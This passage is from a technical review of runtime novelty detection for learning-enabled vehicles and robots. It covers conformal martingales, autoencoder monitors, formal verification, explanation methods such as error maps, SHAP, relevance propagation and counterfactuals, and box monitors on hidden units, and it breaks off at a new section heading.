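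A bound on the whole run is far stronger than a bound on each frame, but the betting capital shrinks during familiar driving, which delays the alarm. With ε = 0.5, an hour of familiar frames reduces the capital so much that a novelty with a p-value of 0.01 in every frame would take about seven minutes to trigger the alarm. Averaging the capital over many values of ε shortens the delay. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes another remedy, which combines bets that start at different times so that some begin shortly before the change.

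### A variational autoencoder in an emergency brake

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied these ideas to a simulated car. Their detector is a variational autoencoder, whose encoder turns an image into a range of possible codes instead of a single one. For each number in the code, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The network draws a random value from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the decoder builds an image from the values it receives. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty:

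½ · Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The sum is over all the numbers in the code, and the penalty is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1. Without the penalty, training could shrink the standard deviations towards zero, and the network would behave like an ordinary autoencoder.

For each camera frame, Cai and Koutsoukos draw several codes, decode each into an image and compare it with the original. Each comparison gives an error, which they convert to a p-value. They combine the frame's p-values into a martingale averaged over all values of the parameter ε. The monitor keeps a running total, adding the logarithm of each frame's martingale, subtracting a constant and setting the total to zero whenever it would fall below that. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

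In the test, a car travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour had to stop behind a stationary car about 100 metres ahead. A neural network estimated the distance from the camera image. Its 8,160 training images and the 2,040 calibration images showed rain of at most 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. Heavier rain changed the camera image without affecting the brakes. In one run, it increased the error in the estimated distance to almost 11 metres, and the cars collided.

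Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 episodes, and the rain exceeded 20 in 92 of them. Besides an autoencoder, they tested a network trained to place all familiar images close to one point. Its score is an image's distance from that point, and it combines p-values from the most recent frames instead of from several codes. The table shows settings that produced no false alarms in the 108 familiar episodes and no misses in the other 92.

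| Detector | Codes per frame, or frames combined | Average delay | Computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5 | 19.8 frames | 19 ms |
| Variational autoencoder | 10 | 18.7 frames | 37 ms |
| Variational autoencoder | 20 | 18.5 frames | 75 ms |
| Distance from one point | 20 | 13.3 frames | 2 ms |

The simulator runs at 20 frames per second, so a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds, and the variational autoencoder with 20 codes is too slow to check every frame. A delay of 18.7 frames is a little under a second, and a car at 95 kilometres per hour covers about 25 metres in that time. Part of the delay is reasonable, because the rain increased gradually and a rain value of 21 looks much like 19.

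The absence of false alarms is an experimental result and does not follow from the theorem. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames, and other settings produced one or two false alarms. They also tested little familiar driving. The 108 familiar episodes total less than 13 minutes if each lasted about 7 seconds, like the one shown in detail. Zero alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 false alarms an hour.

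Cai and Koutsoukos's argument for the variational autoencoder also has a gap, because it assumes that the p-values from one frame are independent even though they all come from the same image. Suppose a familiar image is slightly hard to rebuild, so that all ten of its p-values are 0.05. With ε = 0.5, the capital grows to 3,125 in a single frame. In a fair game this would happen at most once in 3,125 attempts, but about one familiar frame in twenty is that hard to rebuild. They saw a mild form of this effect when the car passed a speed limit sign in a familiar scene. The autoencoder rebuilt the sign badly, and the running total rose.

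### Testing anomalies after selecting them

Engineers make a different error when they search recorded data for the most extreme examples and then test whether those are abnormal. Suppose 20 sensor readings are all normal and an engineer tests only the most extreme one at the 5 percent level. The test will wrongly flag it as abnormal 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), because the engineer chose it for being extreme.

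*Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (Tran, Nguyen and Vo, 2025) corrects for the fact that an autoencoder selected the records being tested. In its main example, a first network makes patient records from two hospitals comparable, and an autoencoder then flags the 5 percent of records with the largest errors. The method measures how far each flagged record deviates from the unflagged ones. It then varies this deviation, holding the rest of the data fixed, to find every value for which the autoencoder would have flagged the same records. The p-value compares the actual deviation only with those values.

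The calculation is possible because networks with ReLU units are linear within each region of their input space. The computer can therefore solve for the exact deviation at which the network enters a new region, without trying every value. In two series of trials, an ordinary test wrongly confirmed as anomalies 45 and 70 percent of the normal records it examined, while the corrected test did so for 5.0 and 5.2 percent.

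The correction assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution with known or separately estimated correlations. That may be reasonable for medical records with 13 measurements, but a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels would require about 8.4 million variances and covariances, and camera noise may not be normal. The method is therefore better suited to reviewing tables of sensor readings after a drive than to checking video during one. It also guarantees only the rate of false alarms, although Tran and colleagues try to keep missed anomalies low.

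### Treating a whole drive as one example

Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable. If the autoencoder reconstructs a puddle badly in one frame, it probably does so in the next, a pattern that shuffling the frames would remove. The p-values for these frames are then all low, and a martingale counts one puddle as many separate pieces of evidence. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this problem for the detector that combines recent frames, but argue that frames within a short window differ mainly by random noise. That is more plausible for a car waiting at a traffic light than for one approaching an obstacle at 95 kilometres per hour.

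Researchers in robotics avoid the problem by calibrating on complete runs. In the simplest version, developers record 99 familiar drives and note the highest score in each. The monitor raises an alarm if any frame of a new drive scores above all 99 of these highs. By the same ranking argument as for single images, this happens in at most 1 percent of familiar drives, however the frames within a drive depend on one another. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves a bound of this kind on the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) lets the threshold change during the run, which helps if a robot's score normally rises whenever it grasps an object.

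This is the best answer to the objection about video, but it needs a lot of data. If the 99 drives last half an hour each, they contain almost 1.8 million frames but count as only 99 examples. The threshold also equals the highest novelty score in about 50 hours of driving, so an input must score even higher to trigger an alarm. The drives must also be exchangeable, so 99 summer drives provide little evidence about false alarms in winter. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* notes the same assumption for robots, whose developers have no calibration runs for tasks the robots have not yet attempted.

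### Missed novelties

A monitor that ignored the camera and drew its scores at random would still produce p-values that satisfy the theorem. With a false-alarm limit of 0.01, it would flag 1 percent of familiar images, as guaranteed, but it would miss 99 percent of novel ones. The bound on false alarms holds regardless of how well the monitor detects novelty, because the proof uses only the ranking of familiar scores and assumes nothing about the scores of novel inputs.

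An autoencoder can do even worse than a random score on some inputs. Bouman and Heskes constructed images with lower reconstruction errors than any training image, and these would normally get a p-value of 1. Combining frames compounds the problem, because with ε = 0.5 each such frame halves the capital and moves the monitor further from an alarm.

A different betting strategy can detect some of these cases. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) studies strategies that use a histogram of earlier p-values to set their bets. A long run of p-values near 1 is as improbable for familiar data as a long run near 0, so the capital of such a strategy would also grow if the camera failed and delivered a plain grey image. It would not grow for an unknown object with an ordinary reconstruction error, or for one that appears for only a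 few frames. According to the same paper, research on conformal martingales has concentrated on the validity of the false-alarm bound, and systematic analyses of how often and how quickly they detect a change are still limited.

Developers can bound the probability that a monitor misses something if they have examples of what it should detect. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies conformal calibration to labelled recordings of the condition to be detected. Suppose 99 recorded drives each include a mattress on the road. The developers find the mattress frame in each drive that was hardest to detect, and set the threshold to catch that frame in 95 of the 99 drives. On a new drive of the same kind, the probability that the monitor catches every mattress frame is then at least 95 percent.

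This is a real guarantee against misses, and it may be the most useful one available for a list of known dangers. But a type of object that appears in 99 recordings is hardly novel, and the guarantee covers only mattresses like those in the recordings, not other objects such as a fallen ladder.

Another response is to stop predicting novelty and predict danger instead, as *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) does. It builds on adaptive conformal inference, which changes the error limit after every prediction:

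αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a small step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. After an error, the limit falls and the next prediction becomes more cautious. Over a long period, the share of errors approaches α, even if the data change and are not exchangeable.

The method works only if the system soon learns whether it was right. A car that predicts where a cyclist will be in one second can check the prediction one second later, but it has no such way to check whether the last frame was novel. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so errors may still cluster in the minutes after conditions change. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns more generally that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and are brittle when the data shift.

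### Proofs about the detector itself

Some engineers want a proof for every case rather than a probability. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) objects that novelty detectors give no deterministic guarantee tied to a safety requirement, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that calibrating a threshold does not turn it into a formal guarantee. Formal verification could supply such a proof by calculating limits on a network's output for every input in a specified set, without testing the inputs one at a time.

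The thermometer autoencoder's score is (x₁ − x₂)²/4, so whenever the two readings differ by at least 2 degrees, the score is at least 1. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 therefore flags every such pair. This proof that the monitor misses none of them requires no calibration data and no assumption of exchangeability.

*Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* (Pal and Johnson, 2022) reports what they believe was the first formal verification of an autoencoder. Their small five-layer network cleans sensor signals of 100 values before a controller uses them. They added a brief spike to a signal and calculated the range of possible outputs. In one example, all 100 output values were guaranteed to stay within 0.0389 of the clean signal, but only 95 within 0.0233.

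They did not use the network to detect novelty, but a result like theirs could support a guarantee against missed anomalies. If a spike raises one input value by 0.5 and the output is certain to stay within 0.0389 of the clean signal, the reconstruction error at that value is at least 0.461. The mean squared error over the 100 values is then at least 0.0021, so any monitor with a threshold below 0.0021 will flag the spike.

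Most work on images has concerned other kinds of detector. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained a classifier so that they could prove its confidence stays low for a novel image and for every version of that image with slightly altered pixels. Their proof passes a lower and an upper limit for each pixel through the network, layer by layer. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) proves that, on one set of images, no small alteration can push its detector's AUROC below 0.982. "Small" means that the squared changes to all pixels sum to at most 0.04, so changing a single pixel value by 0.2 uses up the allowance. These proofs cover an attacker's small alterations to novel images that the developers already have, but not objects that nobody has photographed.

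Verification tools have become much more capable, but researchers have seldom applied them to this problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 sets of test problems, none involving a novelty-detecting autoencoder. The closest tests whether a classifier still recognises handwritten digits after another network has slanted them. Computing time is one obstacle. For six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, a leading tool could not decide 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each.

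*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) added a conformal mode to the tool that Pal and Johnson had used, for networks too large for an exact proof. This mode runs the network on a sample of inputs and gives a probability instead of a certainty. In both modes, the user must specify the set of inputs in advance. A developer can do that for a spike in a signal, but nobody has found a way to write down the set of all images that contain an unknown object.

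## The case for explaining an autoencoder's alarms

A bound on false alarms does not explain any particular alarm. If a monitor stops a car in front of a wet manhole cover, engineers reviewing the recording will want to know whether the cover or something at the edge of the image raised the score. Some researchers therefore propose keeping the autoencoder and using a separate method to produce post-hoc explanations of its decisions. The value of such an explanation depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what determined the score.

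Such explanations have exposed faults in detectors and led to at least one successful repair. But the most obvious explanation of an autoencoder's alarm can point to the wrong part of the input, and the usual tests do not always reveal this.

### What an error map shows

The simplest explanation comes from the score itself. The mean squared error is a sum with one term for each pixel:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²/n

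An error map displays these terms as brightness. It marks where the reconstruction failed, which may not be where the novelty is. Each number in the code affects many pixels, so an unusual object can spoil the reconstruction of familiar parts of the image. The autoencoder may also reconstruct the object quite well. *Detecting Anomalous Faces with 'No Peeking' Autoencoders* (2018) describes how an autoencoder can reproduce part of an unusual face with little error. The paper's remedy is to cover part of the face and make the autoencoder fill the gap from the surroundings.

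A small example shows how badly a map can mislead. Suppose three thermometers hang in one room, and in the training data their readings are always equal. An autoencoder can then use the first reading as its code and repeat it three times:

z = x₁, and x̂ = (z, z, z)

Suppose an autoencoder monitors three thermometers in the same room and copies the first reading to all three outputs. It reconstructs every training input perfectly because the thermometers always agreed during training. One day the room is at 20 degrees, but the first thermometer breaks and shows 26. The autoencoder reconstructs the input (26, 20, 20) as (26, 26, 26), which gives a mean squared error of (0 + 36 + 36)/3 = 24. The error map assigns 12 to each working thermometer and 0 to the broken one, so a technician who trusted it would replace the two working thermometers.

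Because real training data is noisy, the autoencoder tends to learn a code that averages the readings. With the mean as the code, the reconstruction is (22, 22, 22), and two thirds of the error falls on the broken thermometer. The map is roughly right, but it assigns a third of the error to the working thermometers.

### Tracing the error back to its source

Two methods look for the inputs that caused the bad reconstruction. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. For each of the features with the largest errors, the method estimates which inputs pushed its reconstruction away from normal.

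In the thermometer example, the second reading is 20 but its reconstruction is 26. For a normal input of (20, 20, 20), the reconstruction would be 20, so the method must explain a difference of 6 degrees. It switches the readings from their normal values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value of a reading is the change in the reconstruction when that reading switches, averaged over all the orders. Switching the first reading adds 6 degrees in every order, and switching the others adds nothing, so the values are 6, 0 and 0.

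Three readings have only six orders, but 21 features have about two million combinations of normal and actual values, so a program called kernel SHAP estimates each feature's contribution from a sample of combinations. Antwarg and colleagues tested their method on an autoencoder for which they knew the correct explanations, and it picked out the right features. In a user study, it also helped experts understand anomalies in their own field.

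Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*, start from the error map and pass its values backwards through the network. Each unit divides its value, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed. In the basic form of the rule, unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the output of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the final values add up to the score. In the example, the two errors of 12 flow back to the single code unit, which passes all 24 to the first thermometer because the other two have a weight of zero.

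| Thermometer | Reading | Rebuilt as | Error map | Propagated relevance | Shapley value for the second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (broken) | 26 | 26 | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| Second | 20 | 26 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 20 | 26 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Relevance propagation has its own weakness, because its basic rule can explain the same alarm differently when the inputs are measured from a different zero point. If the code is the mean of the readings, the score is 8, and the rule divides it in the ratio 26 : 20 : 20, giving the broken thermometer 3.15 and the others 2.42 each. If the engineer enters the same temperatures as deviations from 20 degrees, the input is (6, 0, 0), and the broken thermometer receives all 8. Other versions of the rule avoid this dependence but make different assumptions. The version that Kobayashi and colleagues used for the first layer in their main test depends only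 on the weights, and would give each thermometer 2.67.

That test used an autoencoder that monitors database activity through 21 features. Kobayashi and colleagues created anomalies by altering one feature at a time, so they knew which feature was responsible. When they set the feature to zero or to a random value, the error map usually ranked it near the top. They then chose values that raised the errors of the other features but not of the altered one, as in the thermometer example. The error map did poorly on these anomalies, while relevance propagation and kernel SHAP still worked well. Relevance propagation was a thousand to ten thousand times faster than kernel SHAP.

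The results on images were less clear. Kobayashi and colleagues used MVTec, a set of product photographs with every defect marked, and measured how well the highlighted pixels matched the damage, with 1 as a perfect match. Over ten kinds of damage, relevance propagation averaged 0.328 and the error map 0.298. Most of that advantage comes from misplaced transistors, which scored 0.888 with relevance propagation and 0.494 with the error map. For the other nine kinds, the simple averages are 0.26 and 0.28. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that the measure is partly at fault, because on hazelnuts their method highlighted pixels right next to the damage.

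### Changing the input until it passes

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to change for the detector to accept it. A computer starts from the flagged input x and changes it in small steps to reduce

cost(x′) + λ · d(x, x′)

The first term is the novelty score of the changed input x′, the second is its distance from the original, and λ sets the balance between them. In the thermometer example, where the alarm threshold is 6, lowering the first reading from 26 to just under 23 is enough to stop the alarm.

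However, the nearest acceptable input may alter every reading a little. If distance is the sum of squared changes, lowering the first reading by 2 and raising the others by 1 each (4 + 1 + 1 = 6) is a smaller change than lowering the first by 3 (9). In *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025) object that such answers spread the useful information over many signals. Their team, led from the truck maker Scania, lets the search change only signals whose reconstruction error stays high for most of the time window.

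On recordings of 11 sensor signals from a truck, this cut the share of altered signals from 99 to 17 percent, and the detector accepted 99 percent of the resulting counterfactuals. In one case, a signal that normally moves almost exactly in step with another had gone flat. The counterfactual restored the missing movement, so an engineer could conclude that the sensor was broken.

The method worked there because the broken sensor also had the large error. In the thermometer example, the selection step would exclude the broken thermometer because its error is 0, and the search would raise the two correct readings instead.

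A counterfactual also does not show that the alarm was justified. In a second test by Srinivasan and colleagues, on a water pump, the autoencoder raised 2,788 correct alarms and 1,573 false ones. The search found counterfactuals that the detector accepted for 68 percent of the correct alarms and the same share of the false ones. Acceptance by the detector is also a weak check. Bouman and Heskes found that an autoencoder can rebuild some inputs almost perfectly even though they are unlike any training data, and a search could end at one of these. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore plotted the truck counterfactuals alongside real recordings, and most of the counterfactuals lay among the normal recordings.

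For images, counterfactuals can show things that a heatmap cannot. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) defined red digits, and 1s of any colour, as normal. A heatmap of a green 7 highlighted the horizontal bar that distinguishes it from a 1, but did not show that the colour mattered. Their method produced two counterfactuals, a green 1 and a red 7. It uses a second network, trained to change an image as little as possible while making it look realistic and lowering its novelty score. For a detector that treated speed signs as normal, this network turned a sign that ends an 80 km/h limit into one that imposes it.

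None of the three detectors in that study was an autoencoder. Two were trained on other images as well as normal ones. The third was trained only on normal images, as autoencoders are, and it was much worse at detecting novelties and produced the worst counterfactuals.

### Testing explanations on a wood planer

An explanation can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers have tried to measure faithfulness. In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) measured it using recordings of an industrial wood planer, which sounds different when a board is broken, stuck or unevenly thick. They turned each ten-second recording into a spectrogram, an image of each frequency's strength over time, and trained two autoencoders on 4,327 recordings of normal operation. One was a standard autoencoder. For the other, they hid 30 percent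 of each spectrogram during training and had the network rebuild the hidden parts from the rest.

They then compared six kinds of explanation against 46 recordings in which experts had marked the intervals where the fault was clearly audible. An explanation scored a hit if one of its peaks fell within a marked second. The standard autoencoder's best F-score was 0.55, from its error map. The masked autoencoder reached 0.63 with a saliency map, which shows how much a small change at each point affects the total error.

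If misses and false highlights were equally common, a score of 0.63 would mean the explanation missed 37 percent of the marked seconds, and 37 percent of the seconds it highlighted were outside the marked intervals. The score is probably optimistic, because it is the best result from many combinations of method and threshold, and Elrashid and colleagues left out recordings whose faults were hard to hear.

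Their second measure tests how much the highlighted parts contribute to the error. They replaced the highlighted parts of the input with the autoencoder's own reconstruction of them, ran the result through the autoencoder again and calculated

faithfulness = max(1 − new error / old error, 0)

For example, if the error falls from 0.04 to 0.03, the faithfulness is 0.25. One version of the test replaced every highlighted moment, and the other replaced only the highlighted seconds that overlapped with the experts' intervals. The masked autoencoder's error map scored highest when only the top few percent of the spectrogram was highlighted.

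This measure favours error maps because it replaces the parts of the input that differ most from the reconstruction. In the thermometer example, the error map highlights the two working thermometers. Replacing their readings with the reconstructed values gives (26, 26, 26), which has an error of 0, so the map gets a perfect faithfulness of 1. An explanation that correctly highlights the broken thermometer gets 0, because that thermometer's reading and its reconstruction are both 26. The comparison with the experts' intervals is therefore the better evidence in this study, and it also favours the masked autoencoder.

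The masked autoencoder provides explanations with little loss in detection performance. Its AUROC averaged 0.864 over five training runs, compared with 0.885 for the standard autoencoder, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

### Detectors that are right for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended gestures by people nearby. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for the same effect in novelty detectors. They took the AUROC and subtracted the match between the explanation and the marked defect, both as percentages. A large difference means the detector finds the anomalies but the explanation points elsewhere.

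Kauffmann and colleagues' autoencoder had an AUROC of 95.0 on photographs of bottles and a Clever Hans score of 69.1, so the match was only 25.9. In one photograph, taken from above, a large contamination was in the middle of the bottle, but the explanation highlighted fine details near the rim. They conclude that the autoencoder could rebuild the contamination more easily than some normal patterns at the rim.

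The error map they use to explain an autoencoder may instead be misleading. Intact bottles also have rims, so if the autoencoder rebuilt every rim equally badly, the error there would not help separate damaged bottles from intact ones. The contamination may therefore have disturbed the code and raised the error at the rim, in which case the detector responded correctly to the contamination even though the map highlighted the rim. Developers could test this by editing the contamination out of the photograph and measuring whether the error at the rim falls.

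A later study from the same group, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), is more convincing because it used an explanation to predict a failure. It examined a simple detector that compares each image, pixel by pixel, with the most similar training images. It divided the detector's score by pixel and by spatial frequency, where low frequencies describe broad shapes and high frequencies describe fine detail and noise. A considerable part of the score came from high frequencies in the background, unrelated to the defects.

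This suggested that the detector would fail if the fine detail changed. Kauffmann and colleagues then shrank the photographs with a better method that smooths the transitions between pixels. The share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 percent, and the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, although the image quality had improved. Blurring the detector's input to remove high frequencies then raised the F1 score to 0.93. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares small patches of an image with stored normal patches, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 after the same change and rose to 0.96 with the blur. The work appeared in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

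These detectors were not autoencoders, but reconstruction error also sums squared pixel differences. An update to a car's camera software could therefore affect an autoencoder similarly. Ordinary testing would miss the problem if all the test images came from the old software.

### Explanations from language models

Two papers from 2026 use language models to put explanations into words. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) worked with PatchCore. They took the difference between each image patch and its closest normal patch, then separated these differences into 64 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input using only a few active features. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accepts images and text, described each feature from example images and labelled it as an anomaly, a distractor or uncertain.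 One distractor was glare on a shiny can, and one anomaly was an upside-down label on a packet.

De Santis and colleagues used the labels to remove distractor features from the detector and strengthen anomaly features. Across 40 product categories, this raised the average AUROC from 0.872 to 0.886, while changing randomly chosen features lowered it to 0.855. The AUROC rose more, from 0.607 to 0.660, in three further categories photographed under changed lighting, positions or backgrounds. Choosing features without the language model, by how well each had separated normal from anomalous examples, lowered the AUROC under these changed conditions to 0.564. The descriptions therefore contained useful information that the example scores did not.

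This is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap, because acting on the explanations improved detection. But unlike a plain autoencoder, the method needs some examples of anomalies. De Santis and colleagues also call the descriptions hypotheses, since nobody knows the true meaning of each feature.

The Clausthal group behind the dependability cage has combined an autoencoder with a language model that writes fault reports. In *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation via Denoising Autoencoders*, Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026) tested car control systems connected to a simulated vehicle and injected faults into the signals. An autoencoder trained on healthy signals detected the faults with an average F1 score of 0.97 across a petrol and an electric vehicle. For each five-second window the autoencoder flagged, the language model received a statistical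 summary of the signals and returned the type of fault, its location, a confidence value and a short explanation.

Without examples in the prompt, the best F1 score for naming the fault was 0.519. With labelled examples, several models made no errors in the highway and urban tests, but the best model named only 73 percent of faults correctly in the non-urban test. The examples came from earlier parts of the same test runs, so the task was easier than naming a fault in a new run.

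The reports explain the fault rather than the alarm. The summary describes how the signals differ from a healthy recording of the same drive, but not how the autoencoder computed its error. So a report can be right about the accelerator pedal even if the autoencoder reacted to something else. Abboush and colleagues give examples of the explanations but do not measure their faithfulness. The language model also cannot report the signals as healthy, so every false alarm produces a report of a fault. On a public road, there would be no healthy recording of the same drive to compare with. The method also takes 3 to 7 seconds per window, which makes it better suited to work after a test than to use during one.

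### Missed novelties and the remaining uses

Only anomalies that trigger an alarm are explained. Srinivasan and colleagues' autoencoders missed 171 of 1,521 anomalous windows from the truck and 1,088 of 3,876 from the water pump, so none of these received an explanation. Explaining accepted inputs as well would help little. In the earlier example with two thermometers, the input (100, 100) has a score of 0, so the error map is blank and relevance propagation has nothing to distribute. This is one reason other researchers prefer monitors with rules that people can read before any alarm occurs.

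During development, however, testers know which inputs are novel and can examine the misses too. Liznerski and colleagues trained a detector with only blue digits as examples of anomalies. Its AUROC on anomalies of all colours was 75, compared with 98 for a detector trained on a broad range of other images. The first detector's counterfactuals looked roughly normal for a blue digit but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight, which suggested that it scored lower because it had learned to react to blue. A developer who finds such a fault can correct it and measure the improvement, so even an imperfect explanation can be useful at this stage.

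Explanations can also help people decide which alarms to examine first. A workshop that receives hundreds of alarms from a fleet of trucks can group those whose explanations point to the same sensor. The decision to slow down or stop cannot wait for a person to read an explanation, but a remote operator could use one to decide whether the vehicle may continue. This use is riskier because the pump test shows that false alarms can come with explanations that look as valid as those for real faults.

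After an accident, investigators know which moments matter, including those when the detector raised no alarm. For these, they can reverse the counterfactual question and look for the smallest change that would have raised one. Liznerski and colleagues' network can already make normal images look anomalous to a detector. For the thermometers at (100, 100), the smallest change that raises an alarm is a slight difference between the two readings. Finding this would show investigators why a fire raised no alarm.

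## The case for monitors with readable decision rules

Some researchers use a monitor whose decision rule people can read before the vehicle drives, instead of explaining an autoencoder's alarms afterwards. A reviewer can then examine which inputs the monitor will flag and which it will accept, and look for novel inputs it would miss.

An ordinary speed check is readable because its rule is a simple comparison and everyone knows what speed means. Many monitors for neural networks also use a simple comparison, but they apply it to numbers inside the guarded network that may have no clear meaning. Others check quantities that people have named, such as an object's length or the amount of rain, but they cannot react to anything people have not named.

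### Boxes around hidden units

A neural network computes several layers of intermediate numbers between its input and its output, each number being the output of one hidden unit, or neuron. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) monitor units in the layers close to the output. They assume these units take similar values for images of the same class and different values for images of different classes.

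The monitor is built after training. The training images are run through the network again, and the lowest and highest values of each watched unit are recorded for each class, using only the images the network classifies correctly. With two units, the ranges for a class form a rectangle, and with more they form a box with one dimension per unit. On the road, the network assigns a class to each new image, and the monitor raises an alarm if any watched unit is outside its range for that class.

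Suppose the first unit ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 for stop signs in training, and the second from 0.1 to 0.4. The network labels a new image as a stop sign, with unit values of 0.5 and 0.7. The first value is inside its range, but the second is above 0.4, so the monitor raises an alarm. A reviewer can repeat this decision by hand and name the unit that caused it.

A box may also contain regions with no training data. The stop signs in the example might form two groups, one with ranges of 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.2, the other with ranges of 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.4. A single box around both groups accepts the point (0.25, 0.35), although no training image lies near it. Autoencoders have similar trouble with gaps between groups of familiar data. Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort the images of each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. In the example, the two small boxes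 cover a seventh of the large box's area and exclude the point.

A reviewer can verify that the monitor accepts every image used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that every alarm would be genuine if no further image of the known classes could enlarge the boxes. Nobody can confirm that condition for road scenes, because that would require checking every image the camera might record. The researchers acknowledge that a point inside a box may still come from an unknown class, and suggest running another detector alongside the monitor to catch such cases.

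Boxes also help with formal verification, even if nobody knows what the units mean. Verification requires a precisely defined set of inputs, and nobody can define the set of all road images. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes how engineers can instead verify only the layers after the watched one, for every combination of values inside a box. Suppose the two units belong to a network that steers a car, and the remaining layers compute the steering angle in degrees as 20v₁ − 30v₂. Within the ranges above, the lowest possible angle is 20 × 0.2 − 30 × 0.4 = −8 and the highest is 20 × 0.9 − 30 × 0.1 = 15.

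As long as the monitor accepts the input, the network cannot steer more than 8 degrees one way or 15 degrees the other, even when the camera shows an unknown object. The steering angle can still be wrong, because the limits allow 15 degrees on a straight road too.

### How well boxes detect novelty

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. They trained each network on some of the classes and treated the rest as novel, then repeated the test with more known classes. When applied to four layers, the monitor took only 2 seconds to check 10,000 digit images.

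In one version of the test, they also used test images of the known classes to build the boxes, to imitate a much larger training set. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, because the monitor never rejects an image used to build it. But the number of detected novelties often barely changed, so the boxes could grow to fit more familiar images without taking in many novel ones.

A developer can also enlarge every box by a fixed proportion. With five known digits, enlarging the boxes by 9 percent was enough to remove all false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues found this value from the test images, so new images could still cause false alarms.

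In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) examined box size more closely. They built 480 monitors for a digit classifier, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve cluster settings. The monitors on the last layer raised few false alarms but missed a very large number of the novel images, even though these were pictures of clothing, which look nothing like digits. Smaller boxes greatly reduced the misses for some classes, but the cluster setting made no difference for four of the ten classes.

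They measure how much empty space clustering removes by dividing the large box into equal cells and calculating the share that the small boxes cover. This grid is the "resolution" in the paper's title. In their five-point example, two small boxes cover 7 of 25 cells, or 28 percent. The share can also be too low, because a box around a single training image would reject almost every new image.

They also draw boxes around the network's mistakes. In another of their examples, with two watched units, the images that the network correctly assigns to class 1 form two groups, and the images it wrongly assigns to class 1 lie between them. A new input can then receive one of three verdicts:

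| Position of the new input | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only in a box of correct answers | accept |
| In a box of correct answers and a box of mistakes | uncertain |
| Anywhere else | reject |

If one box surrounds both groups of correct answers, it contains the entire box around the mistakes, and every input in the overlap is uncertain. Using a separate box for each group removes the overlap. A reviewer can therefore see where the network's right and wrong answers have similar internal values, and whether smaller boxes separate them. However, the mistakes all involve known classes, and an unknown object may produce values far from those of any of these mistakes.

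Developers also have to choose which layer to watch. The last layer was best for a network that classified digits, but the fourth from last was usually better for one that classified clothing. Wu and colleagues report that there is no general rule for predicting the best layer, so developers have to test the layers, which requires examples of novelties.

### Asking a person to label the alarms

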